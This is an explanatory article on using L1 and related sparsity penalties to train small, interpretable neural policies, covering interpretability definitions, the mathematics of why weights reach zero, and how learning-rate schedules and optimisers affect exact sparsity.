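# Sparsity regularisation for interpretable neural policies

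## Policies, weights and what it means to understand a model

Sparsity regularisation trains a neural network so that most of its weights end up at exactly zero. Engineers mostly use it to save memory and computing time. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 300 papers, reports that current methods can shrink a network 10 to 100 times without much loss of accuracy. Some researchers instead want a network with so few nonzero weights that a person can follow what it does. Work from the late 1980s already described sparse versions of networks with tens to hundreds of parameters as easier to interpret, but the survey leaves open whether this holds for networks with millions or billions.

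Neural policies are neural networks that choose actions for a game-playing program, a robot or a planning system. Anyone responsible for such a system will want to know what it will do, and why, before it acts.

### A policy small enough to print

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) prints a complete policy for MountainCar, a standard toy problem in which a car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill. The policy takes two numbers as input, the car's position and velocity. It computes a score for each of three actions and selects the action with the highest score.

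| Action | Weight on position | Weight on velocity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push left | 0.969 | −30.830 | 0.575 |
| No push | −0.205 | 22.592 | −0.630 |
| Push right | −0.763 | 8.237 | 0.054 |

Each score is the position times the first number in the row, plus the velocity times the second, plus the third. The first two numbers are weights. The third is a bias, which is the score when both observations are zero. For a car near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5 and rolling right at 0.02, the three scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes right. If the car is rolling left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the policy pushes left. The rule is roughly to push the car the way it is already rolling, which rocks it back and forth until it has enough speed to get over the top.

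A neural network stacks many such sums in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias and applies a simple fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. A weight of zero is equivalent to a missing connection. Two neighbouring layers of 64 units have 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights between them, so even a small network can have thousands of weights. A policy's weight count is the number of its nonzero parameters, including biases. The MountainCar policy has a weight count of nine.

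### How training sets the weights

Training usually starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples. The training program works out the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. It then moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The learning rate sets the size of the step:

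new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

If a weight is 0.50 and its gradient is 2, one gradient descent step changes the weight to 0.30 at a learning rate of 0.1, or to 0.498 at a learning rate of 0.001. Sparsity regularisation adds a penalty on the weights to the loss, so each step balances success at the task against keeping the weights small.

The task part of the loss can come from two sources. One is imitation learning, in which a teacher supplies the right answers. *ASNets* (Toyer, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2019) uses a conventional planning program as the teacher. For each situation, the planner marks every available action as optimal or not, and the loss falls as the network puts more probability on the optimal ones. Imitation methods differ in which situations the teacher labels. Behaviour cloning, the simplest, uses the situations that the teacher itself gets into. DAgger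 instead lets the student act and records what the teacher would have done in the situations the student reaches, including those it reaches by mistake. Kohler and colleagues fitted roughly 40,000 small policies and found DAgger clearly better than behaviour cloning on simple control problems and simulated robots.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent without a teacher. The agent acts, the environment returns a reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward over the long run more probable. The reward can provide little information. In the small grid game used in *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025), the agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step. Toyer and colleagues also tried a basic form of reinforcement learning on their planning networks, but found it too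 inefficient to train them in a reasonable time.

Researchers can also chain the two methods. Kohler and colleagues took large networks that others had trained by reinforcement learning and used them as teachers for small policies. A small policy trained by imitation shows that a small rule for the task exists, but not that training on reward alone would have found it.

### Measuring and cutting weights

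A penalty needs a measure of how much weight a network has, and three measures are common. The list (3, 0, −4, 0) can serve as an example.

- The L0 norm counts the entries that are not zero, which gives 2.
- The L1 norm adds up the absolute values, which gives 7.
- The L2 norm takes the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives 5.

The weight count is the L0 norm of the parameters. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every entry in the list doubles the other two norms but leaves the L0 norm at 2. It matters most for sparsity but is the most awkward of the three to train on, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when a weight leaves zero and has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The L1 norm is the usual substitute, though an imperfect one, since the list (1.75, 1.75, 1.75, 1.75) also has an L1 norm of 7 but contains no zeros.

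Magnitude pruning is a blunter method that sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, either all those below a threshold or all but a fixed number of the largest. Practitioners then usually retrain the remaining weights, and often repeat the cycle several times. Hoefler and colleagues rate it among the simplest and most effective methods, but it assumes that small weights have little effect. They give a toy example where this assumption fails. The loss is 2x² + 0.5y², and training has stopped at x = 0.1 and y = −0.3, where the loss is 0.065. Magnitude pruning removes x, which has the smaller absolute value, and this reduces the loss to 0.045. Removing y instead would have reduced it to 0.02.

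The sparsity discussed so far is in the weights, but activations can also be sparse. In a weight-sparse network few connections exist, and the same ones are missing for every input. A network with sparse activations may have every connection, but only a few units are active on any one input, and which ones are active depends on the input. ReLU units produce some activation sparsity without any regularisation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, impose both kinds on small language models. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 and about 1 activation in 4 are non-zero. They class mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only a few of many sub-networks, as weight-dense because almost all their weights are non-zero. Using only a few sub-networks reduces the computation per input but doesn't make the whole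 model easier to read.

### What "understanding" could mean

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called their models interpretable without saying what that meant, and he distinguished several possible meanings. Two of these meanings matter most for sparse policies.

The first is simulability (Lipton spells it "simulatability"). A model as a whole is simulable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Decomposability concerns the model's parts, and requires that each input, parameter and calculation have its own intuitive explanation.

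The MountainCar policy passes the first test because a person can work out its output with pencil and paper. It does fairly well on the second. The weight of −30.830 means that rolling left counts heavily in favour of pushing left, but the bias of 0.054 is harder to put into words.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, treats any simulable model as decomposable. That seems too strong given Lipton's wording, because a person can carry out a multiplication without knowing why the multiplier has the value it has. Decomposable models are not always simulable either. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts additive models, which compute a separate curve for each input and sum the results, as decomposable even though they are computationally complex. A person can examine each curve separately without being able to run the whole model by hand.

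The number of weights is a reasonable first guess at a model's simulability, but Lipton pointed out that a model's size does not always match the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a chain of yes-or-no questions, may have thousands of nodes while any single prediction passes through only a dozen. Lipton also denied that trees and linear models are inherently interpretable, because a large enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

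Kohler and colleagues rewrote every policy as plain step-by-step code, then measured running time as a proxy for the work of one decision and file size as a proxy for the work of reading the whole policy. Trees were simpler than neural networks by running time, but a network could be simpler by file size than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The study did not test the effect of sparsity. Both proxies are measured on a computer, so it would take experiments with human participants to show whether people can simulate small models.

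The number of weights is an even weaker guide to decomposability. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Such a model may have only a few weights, but each is still easy to misread.

There is now direct evidence from language models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, took weights one at a time, set each to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A second language model then proposed short rules for those places, and the researchers checked the best rule on fresh text. In two sparse models, about 15% and 10% of the sampled non-zero weights passed the strictest version of the test. In two dense models 1.5% and 0.4% did. Sparsity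 helped a great deal, then, and the large majority of the surviving weights still had no short description that held up. (The test asks only when a weight matters, which is less than a full account of what it does.)

### What a count counts

Networks often use the same weight in many places. For example, an image network may slide one filter of 3 × 3 weights across a picture of 28 × 28 pixels. The filter fits in 676 positions, so its nine stored weights give 6,084 connections. A paper can correctly report either nine or 6,084 as the size of the layer.

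The same thing happens in planning, on a larger scale. The Action Schema Network (ASNet) of Toyer and colleagues builds a different network for every planning problem but uses one set of weights for all of them. Actions of the same type, such as driving from one place to another, share parameters whichever places are involved. The number of parameters therefore stays fixed as problems grow, while the number of units and connections increases. One of their policies drives across a road network with a limited supply of spare tyres. It has 7,634 parameters, and on a large map the network computes tens of thousands of activations for a single decision. They also used an L1 penalty to train a policy with eight non-zero parameters for the same problem.

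The network stores only eight numbers, but it applies them all over the map, so the count does not measure how much arithmetic a decision takes. Someone who wants to understand the rule has only eight numbers to read, but checking one decision on a big map by hand means applying the rule many times. This is another example of Lipton's gap between a model's size and the work of computing a decision, and it is a good reason to ask whether any small number counts stored parameters, connections in the unrolled network or values computed during one decision.

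A network can lose most of its parameters and still have far more than anyone can keep in mind at once. Soligo and colleagues could remove 85% of the parameters of their sparse grid-game agents without lowering average performance. Their policy network has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and four possible actions, which gives 4,864 weights and 132 biases, or 4,996 parameters. If the 85% applies evenly to this network, about 750 remain.

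Sparsity percentages are even more misleading for larger networks. A network with a billion weights still has a million non-zero weights at 99.9% sparsity, while the MountainCar policy has a sparsity of 0%. Gao and colleagues report that keeping their sparse language models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters remains an unsolved problem.

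## The mathematics of the L1 penalty: why weights reach zero

An L1 penalty adds the L1 norm of the weights, multiplied by a penalty coefficient λ (lambda), to the training loss. The coefficient sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task. *Adaptive Norm-Based Regularization for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the L1 penalty is still one of the most widely used ways to make a network sparse. The case of a single weight shows why an L1 penalty produces exact zeros and an L2 penalty doesn't.

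### One weight

Suppose the task loss alone would set a weight w to some preferred value a, and that this loss grows with the squared distance from a. With the penalty, training minimises

(w − a)²/2 + λ|w|

Take a to be positive. A negative w can't be best, because moving it up to zero lowers both terms. For positive w the slope of the total is w − a + λ, which equals zero at w = a − λ. If a is larger than λ, that is the minimum. If a is smaller than λ, the slope is positive everywhere to the right of zero, so the total rises as soon as w leaves zero, and the best value is zero itself. Negative preferred values behave as a mirror image:

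- if a > λ, then w = a − λ
- if a < −λ, then w = a + λ
- otherwise w = 0

This rule, called soft thresholding, moves every value towards zero by λ, stopping at zero if the value would otherwise cross it. With λ = 0.1, a preferred value of 0.30 becomes 0.20 and one of 0.05 becomes 0.

The L2 version replaces λ|w| with λw²/2. The slope becomes w − a + λw, and the minimum is at a/(1 + λ), so 0.30 becomes about 0.273 and 0.05 becomes about 0.045. No value of λ, however large, gives an exact zero, because the slope of the L2 penalty, λw, shrinks with the weight. The slope of the L1 penalty stays at λ however small the weight gets.

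By the same reasoning, an L1 penalty can keep any weight in any network at zero as long as a small move in either direction would lower the task loss by less than λ per unit of weight. If the network uses one weight in many places, as in the planning networks of Toyer and colleagues, the reductions in loss from all those places add up, but the penalty applies to the weight only once. Weights that help in many places therefore tend to stay nonzero.

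Robert Tibshirani popularised the method in statistics as the lasso. His paper *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (1996) derives the soft-thresholding rule for linear regression with uncorrelated inputs and credits the same formula to earlier work by Donoho and Johnstone on signal recovery. The paper also explains the general case geometrically, replacing the penalty with a cap on |w₁| + |w₂|. The allowed region is then a square with its corners on the axes. The curves of equal loss are ellipses around the unpenalised solution, and the first ellipse to touch the square often touches it at a corner, where one weight is zero. An L2 cap gives a circle, which has no corners for the ellipse to touch.

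Tibshirani tried the lasso on medical data with eight possible predictors of a prostate cancer marker. The lasso kept three, the same three found by searching for the best subset of predictors.

Soft thresholding also shrinks the weights it keeps, leaving each one λ closer to zero than it would be without the penalty. This distorts the proportions between weights as well as their sizes. With λ = 0.1, for example, weights of 0.30 and 0.15 become 0.20 and 0.05, so their ratio rises from two to four. The weights of a sparse policy therefore partly reflect the penalty, not just how much each input matters. A simple remedy is to hold the zero weights at zero and retrain the others without the penalty. Penalising the number of non-zero weights directly would also avoid the shrinkage, but it needs extra machinery, such as trainable on-off gates.

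### A path through several layers

In a network with hidden layers, an observation influences an action only through several weights in series. If every unit on an isolated path of D weights is active, ReLU passes each unit's input on unchanged, and the strength of the effective connection, c, is the product of the D weights. Many sets of weights give the same product, so we need to find the smallest L1 penalty among them.

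The ordinary average of D positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean, the D-th root of their product. Applied to the absolute values of the weights, this gives

|w₁| + … + |w_D| ≥ D|c|^(1/D)

The two sides are equal only when all the weights have the same size. A connection of strength 0.25 has an L1 norm of 1 if its two weights are 0.5 and 0.5, but 1.25 if they are 1 and 0.25. Training on the individual weights is therefore equivalent, at best, to training on c with a penalty of λD|c|^(1/D). This is the plain L1 penalty for D = 1, and for D = 2 it is 2λ√|c|, which is infinitely steep at zero.

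To see what the steepness does, suppose that the task alone would give the two-layer path a positive strength a. The total to minimise is

(c − a)²/2 + 2λ√c

If the path survives, the slope at its final strength is zero, which requires a = c + λ/√c. Keeping the path must also cost no more than removing it, and removal costs a²/2. Setting the two costs equal and simplifying gives the break-even condition a = c/2 + 2λ/√c. Both equations hold together only when c/2 = λ/√c, which means

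c = (2λ)^(2/3) and a = 3c/2

With λ = 0.01, c is about 0.074 and a about 0.111. As a check, keeping the path at these values adds 0.0061 to the objective (0.0007 from lost accuracy and 0.0054 from the penalty), the same as removing it. So a two-layer path is worth keeping only if its preferred strength exceeds about 0.11, whereas the threshold for a single weight is only 0.01. For D layers, the same steps give (2(D − 1)λ)^(D/(2D − 1)) as the smallest strength a surviving path can have.

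| Layers in the path | Preferred strength needed | Strength of the weakest survivor | Size of each of its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | just above 0 | just above 0 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.271 |
| 3 | 0.181 | 0.145 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.234 | 0.200 | 0.669 |

All rows use λ = 0.01. A single layer can keep arbitrarily small weights, but a path through several layers either has substantial strength or is zero. This should make it easier to tell important connections from unimportant ones.

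*Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) studies this kind of calculation in general. It defines a function's representation cost as the lowest penalty of any set of weights that computes the function. For ReLU networks with an L2 penalty and more than two layers, it proves under mild conditions that this lowest penalty is nonconvex, so the average of two functions with low penalties can have a higher penalty than either. The isolated path's lowest L2 penalty is also nonconvex with three or more layers, because it is proportional to |c|^(2/D), while an L1 penalty makes it nonconvex with only two.

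In real networks, unlike the isolated path, many paths share the same weights. Suppose other paths already keep a hidden unit's incoming weight at 0.5. Adding one outgoing weight then increases the penalty only through that new weight, as in the one-layer case, and at λ = 0.01 it lowers the penalised loss for any preferred strength above 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Reusing a unit already in use adds much less penalty than opening a new one, so an L1 penalty should tend to concentrate connections on few units.

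### Splitting weights on purpose

The effect of depth can also make the L1 penalty easier to optimise. The penalty has a kink at zero, where the sparse solutions lie, and ordinary gradient steps tend to overshoot zero instead of landing on it. Weight factorisation replaces each weight w with a product u × v and puts an L2 penalty, (u² + v²)/2, on the two factors. This is never less than |uv| and equals it when |u| = |v|, so the smallest possible penalty for a given w is |w|. Minimising the smooth L2 penalty therefore has the same effect as an L1 penalty on w. After training, the factors multiply back into a single weight, so the final network is no larger.

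The factoring trick goes back to the 1990s. *spred* (Ziyin and Wang, 2022) proved that it is exact for any differentiable loss, including a neural network's. Every local minimum of the factored problem corresponds to a local minimum of the original L1 problem, and vice versa. Factoring therefore adds no bad local minima, but it doesn't remove any that the L1 problem already had.

*Deep Weight Factorization* (Kolb, Weber and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to D factors per weight, which gives a penalty proportional to |w|^(2/D). With three factors, the exponent is 2/3. Such a penalty penalises small weights more than L1 does and large ones less, so it also shrinks the surviving weights less. On a small image classifier held at 80% accuracy, ordinary L1 training followed by pruning needed about twice as many weights as the two-factor version and three times as many as the three-factor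 version. On a larger image network, the three-factor version cut the number of weights 1,456-fold and the two-factor version 1,169-fold, with accuracy within ten percentage points of the dense network's. Using more than four factors brought no further gain and made training harder.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization, Weight Decay, and Adaptive Learning*, use a related scheme in which all the factors of a weight are equal, and adjust the step size for each weight separately. They too report sparser image classifiers than plain L1 gives at similar accuracy. These results show that optimising the penalty better can remove more weights, but neither group tested how many weights a policy could lose.

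### Dead paths and vanishing units

Depth also makes removal hard to reverse. A single weight at zero becomes nonzero again once the magnitude of its task-loss gradient exceeds λ. In a two-layer path, the gradient for w₁ is the slope of the task loss with respect to c, multiplied by w₂, and the gradient for w₂ is the same slope multiplied by w₁. If both weights are zero, both gradients are zero, so gradient descent cannot restore the path, however useful it would be.

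A path with one zero weight can recover only while its other weight is large enough. Suppose the preferred strength is 0.1, λ is 0.01, and the weights are 0 and 0.5. The task pulls on the first weight with a force of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which exceeds the penalty of 0.01. While the first weight is zero, the task exerts no pull on the second, so the penalty shrinks it. Once the second weight falls below 0.1, the pull on the first is less than 0.01 and the path cannot recover.

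The opposite error is also possible. For λ = 0.01 and preferred strengths between about 0.088 and 0.111, training can settle on a two-layer path even though removing it would give a lower penalised loss. Which of the two errors occurs depends on the initial weights.

Factored weights have the same weakness. Kolb and colleagues prove that once all the factors of a weight are zero, gradient training keeps them at zero. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the correct value of a weight is 1 and training starts at −1. With three or more equal factors and a small fixed step size, the weight approaches zero but never crosses it, because its gradient shrinks as it gets closer. Their separate step sizes are meant to counter this.

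Whole units can vanish by the same mechanism. If all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, nothing it computes reaches the output. Its incoming weights then get no gradient from the task, so the penalty shrinks them to zero as well. In *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks*, Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues (2026) prove that a group of units cut off from the rest of a ReLU network stays cut off. They also show that idealised training with infinitely small steps and no penalty never reaches such a state in finite time.

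In an experiment on a small breast cancer dataset, a penalty that Nurisso and colleagues designed to disconnect units removed about 18 of 20 hidden units. Plain L1 did about as well, which surprised them because it penalises individual weights rather than units. They leave the theory open, but a plausible part of the explanation is that reusing units already in heavy use adds little to the L1 penalty.

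L2 left all 20 units active in that experiment, but *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) shows that L2 implicitly favours sparsity in ReLU networks. If a unit's incoming and outgoing weights have L2 norms p and q, scaling one set up and the other down by the same factor can reduce the penalty from (p² + q²)/2 to pq. Because pq has no squared terms, the reason L2 never reaches zero no longer applies to whole units, though it still applies to individual weights inside a surviving unit. The theory describes the optimal solution, which a particular training run with a particular coefficient may never reach. The contrast between L1 and L2 is therefore sharp for single weights but less so for units.

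### Lowering the penalty without removing anything

The rescaling behind that result works for any ReLU unit. Doubling the unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Training can therefore reduce an L1 penalty by rescaling, but only up to a point. If the incoming weights add up to 4 in absolute value and the outgoing ones to 1, the total is 5. Halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing ones gives 2 + 2 = 4, the lowest total any rescaling can reach. *Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks* (2020) compares plain L1 with an alternative penalty that adds up the absolute products of the weights along every path. Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change those products.

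Normalisation layers let a network reduce its L1 penalty without setting any weights to zero. Such a layer subtracts the mean from a unit's output and divides by the standard deviation, so the result always has the same spread. If every weight into the unit shrinks a thousandfold, the division cancels the change. The L1 penalty on those weights falls by 99.9%, but the network behaves as before, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that most implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. The gradient of the task loss with respect to each shrunken weight also becomes a thousand times larger, so the same penalty strength λ has a thousand times less influence on which weights should be zero.

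A falling penalty is therefore poor evidence of growing sparsity in a network with normalisation layers. One remedy is to hold the L2 norm of each unit's incoming weights at 1. For a unit with 64 inputs, the L1 norm can then range from 1, when only one weight is non-zero, to 8, when all the weights are equal in size. Training can then lower the penalty only by concentrating the weight in fewer connections.

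### What the theory does not promise

Even a perfectly optimised L1 penalty need not give the network with the fewest nonzero weights. Xu and colleagues construct a case with 100 weights, which count as good enough if they lie within √99 (about 9.95) of the point where all of them equal 1. A single weight of 1 with 99 zeros just qualifies, with an L1 penalty of 1. Setting all 100 weights to about 0.005 also just qualifies, with a penalty of about 0.5. Minimising the L1 penalty therefore keeps every weight, while minimising the sum of the weights' square roots would favour the solution with 99 zeros.

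An L1 penalty can also leave needless units in a network. *Nonconvex regularization for sparse neural networks* (2020) considers a penalty on the outgoing weights only. Splitting one unit into two near-copies that divide its outgoing weight between them then leaves the penalty unchanged and may fit the data slightly better. Penalising the incoming weights as well discourages such splits, because each copy needs its own incoming weights. A path whose incoming and outgoing weights multiply to 0.16 has a minimum penalty of 0.8 through one unit and about 1.13 when split equally between two.

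Statisticians have also studied whether L1 finds the right inputs. In a linear model, these are the inputs whose true weights are not zero, and the set of them is called the support. According to *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008), Zhao and Yu, Zou, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann all found that the lasso reliably recovers the support, with the correct signs, only under what is now called the irrepresentable condition. Roughly, the irrelevant inputs must not resemble the relevant ones too closely.

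For example, suppose two independent inputs both matter and have positive weights. A third does not matter, but it equals 0.6 times the first plus 0.6 times the second plus some noise. Apart from the noise, a weight of 1 on the third input has the same effect as weights of 0.6 on each of the other two, but it adds 1 to the L1 penalty instead of 1.2. The lasso will therefore give the irrelevant input a nonzero weight. The condition requires the sum of the two coefficients, each multiplied by the sign of the corresponding true weight, to stay below 1 in absolute value, and here it is 1.2. If the two true weights had opposite signs, the sum would be zero and the lasso would leave the third input out.

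*Constraints and Conditions* (2016) shows that without noise the condition is also almost sufficient to exclude irrelevant inputs, but selecting every relevant input also requires the true weights to be large enough compared with λ. The condition becomes hard to meet with many inputs, and *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) gives this as the reason the lasso tends to select many irrelevant ones. The estimated weights can still approach their true values when the condition fails, so good predictions don't show that the selection was right. This matters for policies because their observations are often strongly correlated. For example, a robot's joints move together, and successive positions of a ball are nearly the same.

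The L1 penalty does not determine how weight is split between exact duplicates. If two sensors report the same number and the policy needs a total weight of 0.3 on them, splits of 0.3 and 0, 0.2 and 0.1, and 0.15 and 0.15 all have the same L1 penalty. An L2 penalty would split the weight evenly. In a deeper network, the square-root effect favours using only one of the two sensors, and the starting weights determine which one.

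These theorems are about linear models. A network with hidden layers has no single correct support to recover, because swapping two hidden units moves the zeros without changing the function. Xu and colleagues prove a recovery result for factored weights that allows nonlinear losses, but they concede that its assumptions are hard to check in deep networks.

Starting weights can affect the result of training even without a penalty. Nurisso and colleagues trained a toy network with three hidden units to output the negative of the sum of two inputs. It succeeded when one weight started at √3 but failed when that weight started at 1, because an output weight could then never change sign. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can therefore produce sparse policies that rely on different inputs, so if one policy ignores an input, that is weak evidence that the input isn't useful for the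 task.

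## Training schedules: how the optimiser turns small weights into zeros

Soft thresholding describes the weights that minimise the penalised loss, many of which are exactly zero. Gradient descent only approaches that minimum in steps, which almost never land exactly on zero. The learning rate and its schedule strongly affect how many of the unneeded weights get close to zero before training ends, and how close they get.

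### Why gradient steps miss zero

Write η (eta) for the learning rate and g for the gradient of the task loss. One gradient step on the penalised loss is

- new w = w − η(g + λ) if w is positive
- new w = w − η(g − λ) if w is negative

If a weight is useless for the task, g is zero and each step moves the weight towards zero by ηλ. Once the weight is less than ηλ from zero, the next step takes it past zero, and the step after that brings it back because the penalty now pushes the other way. The weight then alternates between two values ηλ apart, one on either side of zero, for as long as the learning rate stays the same. If g is nonzero but smaller in magnitude than λ, the weight can land up to 2ηλ from zero.

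Kumar (2024), in *GD doesn't make the cut*, proves that if the loss is just the L1 penalty, the learning rate is constant and the starting weights are random, then with probability 1 no weight is ever exactly zero. Langford, Li and Zhang (2008), in *Sparse Online Learning via Truncated Gradient*, point out that a gradient step adds two floating-point numbers, and very few pairs of such numbers sum to zero.

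A stronger penalty makes the jumps larger. In Kumar's example, two weights start at 0.5053 and the learning rate is 0.01. With λ = 1, they end up switching between 0.0053 and −0.0047. With λ = 100, each step has length 1, so they switch between 0.5053 and −0.4947 and never get close to zero.

The same thing seems to have happened in a real network. Kumar fine-tuned an image classifier with an L1 penalty, using plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate of 0.003, and counted the weights smaller than 0.00001 in magnitude. More than 90% of the weights were that small with a penalty coefficient (λ) of 0.002, but fewer than 0.2% were with a coefficient of 2. The jump length, which is the learning rate times λ, accounts for both numbers. At λ = 2 it is 0.006, and if the weights are spread evenly between −0.006 and 0.006, about 0.17% of them fall below the cut-off. At λ = 0.002 it is 0.000006,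 so any weight that has reached the band between −0.000006 and 0.000006 is below the cut-off. Kumar takes the result as evidence against using L1 for pruning, but it is stronger evidence against using a constant learning rate.

### A high rate first, then a low one

A lower learning rate narrows the band but also makes every weight change more slowly. The table shows this trade-off for λ = 0.01 and a weight that starts at 0.5 and has no use in the task.

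| Learning rate | Movement per step, and width of the band | Steps to reach zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 50,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 500,000 |

Using the high rate first and then the low rate takes about 5,100 steps instead of 500,000. After 5,000 steps at 0.01, the weight is within 0.0001 of zero. At 0.0001, it needs at most 100 more steps to enter the narrow band. A high rate followed by decay therefore suits an L1 penalty.

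The learning rate can also decay too early. The penalty can move a weight by at most λ times the sum of all the learning rates used in training. Suppose the rate starts at 0.01 and falls tenfold every 1,000 steps. The sum then never exceeds about 11.1, so with λ = 0.01 the penalty can move a weight by only 0.11. A useless weight that starts at 0.5 ends at about 0.39 and looks important. Convergence proofs usually require the learning rates to add up to infinity, and Kumar points out that the common practice of cutting the rate by a fixed factor at intervals violates this requirement.

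### Noise in the gradient

These calculations assume that the task gradient of a useless weight is zero at every step. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, so the estimate fluctuates around zero, often by much more than λ. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Training for L1-regularized Log-linear Models with Cumulative Penalty* (Tsuruoka, Tsujii and Ananiadou, 2009) plots a typical case from a language-processing model. The weight jumps up whenever its input occurs in the current example, and then the penalty slowly pulls it back towards zero. If the input occurs near the end of training, the weight has no time to return to zero.

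Treating the weight as a random walk with a steady pull towards zero gives a rough estimate of the damage. If the gradient fluctuates with standard deviation σ, the weight's average distance from zero settles at about

ησ²/(2λ)

With σ = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01, this is 0.005, or 50 times the width of the noise-free band. Lowering the rate to 0.0001 reduces it to 0.00005. Here a larger λ does bring the weights closer to zero, until the jumps described above dominate. Larger batches also help, because averaging over 100 times as many examples divides σ² by 100. Noise should matter more in reinforcement learning than in imitation learning, because the gradient there also depends on which episodes the agent happened to play.

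### What Adam changes

Most neural networks are trained with Adam or a variant of it instead of plain gradient descent. Adam moves each weight in proportion to the average of its recent gradients divided by their typical size. A weight with small gradients therefore moves about as fast as one with large gradients.

Without noise, the only gradient on a useless weight comes from the penalty and always has size λ. Adam divides by that size, so each step is about η whatever the coefficient. Kumar proves that RMSProp, an older method with the same division, follows a path on a pure L1 loss that doesn't depend on λ. At a learning rate of 0.01, Adam moves such a weight from 0.5 to zero in about 50 steps, whereas plain gradient descent with λ = 0.01 takes 5,000. But the weight then oscillates in a band 0.01 wide instead of 0.0001. Adam's averaging also gives the weight momentum, which can carry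 it several steps past zero. A low final learning rate is therefore even more important with Adam.

When the gradient is noisy, Adam's divisor is roughly σ, and the penalty moves the weight by about ηλ/σ per step. Weights with noisier gradients therefore drift towards zero more slowly. The minimum doesn't move, because Adam divides the task gradient and the penalty by the same number. But training ends after a limited number of steps, so two equally useless weights can finish at quite different sizes.

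### Cutting off what is left

The usual remedy is to train with the penalty and then set every weight below some cut-off to zero. The resulting weight count can depend heavily on the cut-off. Under the random-walk estimate above, with σ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, a cut-off removes the following share of useless weights:

| Cut-off | Final learning rate 0.01 | Final learning rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.2% | 18% |
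| 0.0001 | 2% | 86% |
| 0.001 | 18% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 86% | nearly 100% |

With the lower final learning rate, any cut-off from 0.001 to 0.01 gives nearly the same count, but with the higher rate, no cut-off cleanly separates useless weights from small useful ones. A paper is therefore much more informative if it reports how its count changes with the cut-off instead of giving a single number.

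Some cut-offs depend on the weights. In *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Davelouis, Martin and Bowling (2025) trained game-playing agents with Adam and an L1 penalty for 5 million steps, then removed every hidden-layer weight whose magnitude was below the average. They tuned the penalty coefficient until this removed about 91% of the weights, to match other sparse networks in their comparison. The rule suits that purpose, but it would remove many weights even from a network that training had not made sparse. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, as they often do before training, about 57% have a below-average magnitude.

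Langford and colleagues warn that a weight can be near zero because it is useless or because training has hardly updated it yet. In a policy, a weight that has hardly been updated could be one that matters only in rare situations, which may be the situations an inspector cares about.

### Reaching exact zeros during training

During training, each proximal step takes a gradient step on the task loss alone, then soft-thresholds the result by ηλ. With η and λ both at 0.01 and no task gradient, a weight of 0.00005 becomes exactly 0. On the next step, the task gradient g may move it to −ηg, but thresholding returns it to zero unless |g| is larger than λ. This is the same condition as in the mathematics of the penalty, so the zeros are stable when the gradients are accurate. Large weights take just as long to reach zero, and a weight of 0.5 still needs 5,000 steps.

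Kumar objects that the theory behind proximal steps assumes a smooth task loss, which ReLU networks don't have, so the result may be sparse without being optimal. A more practical problem is that combining the step with Adam can weaken the penalty. If Adam divides a weight's task gradient g by σ but the program still thresholds by ηλ, the weight stays at zero only when g/σ is below λ, so with σ = 0.1 the penalty is ten times weaker than intended. Dividing each weight's threshold by its σ corrects this.

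Noise also undoes many of the zeros. If σ is 0.1 and λ is 0.01, more than nine batches in ten have a gradient large enough to move a useless weight away from zero. *Stabilized Sparse Online Learning for Sparse Data* (2016) likewise argues that standard gradient descent fails to keep weights at zero because it uses gradients from single examples.

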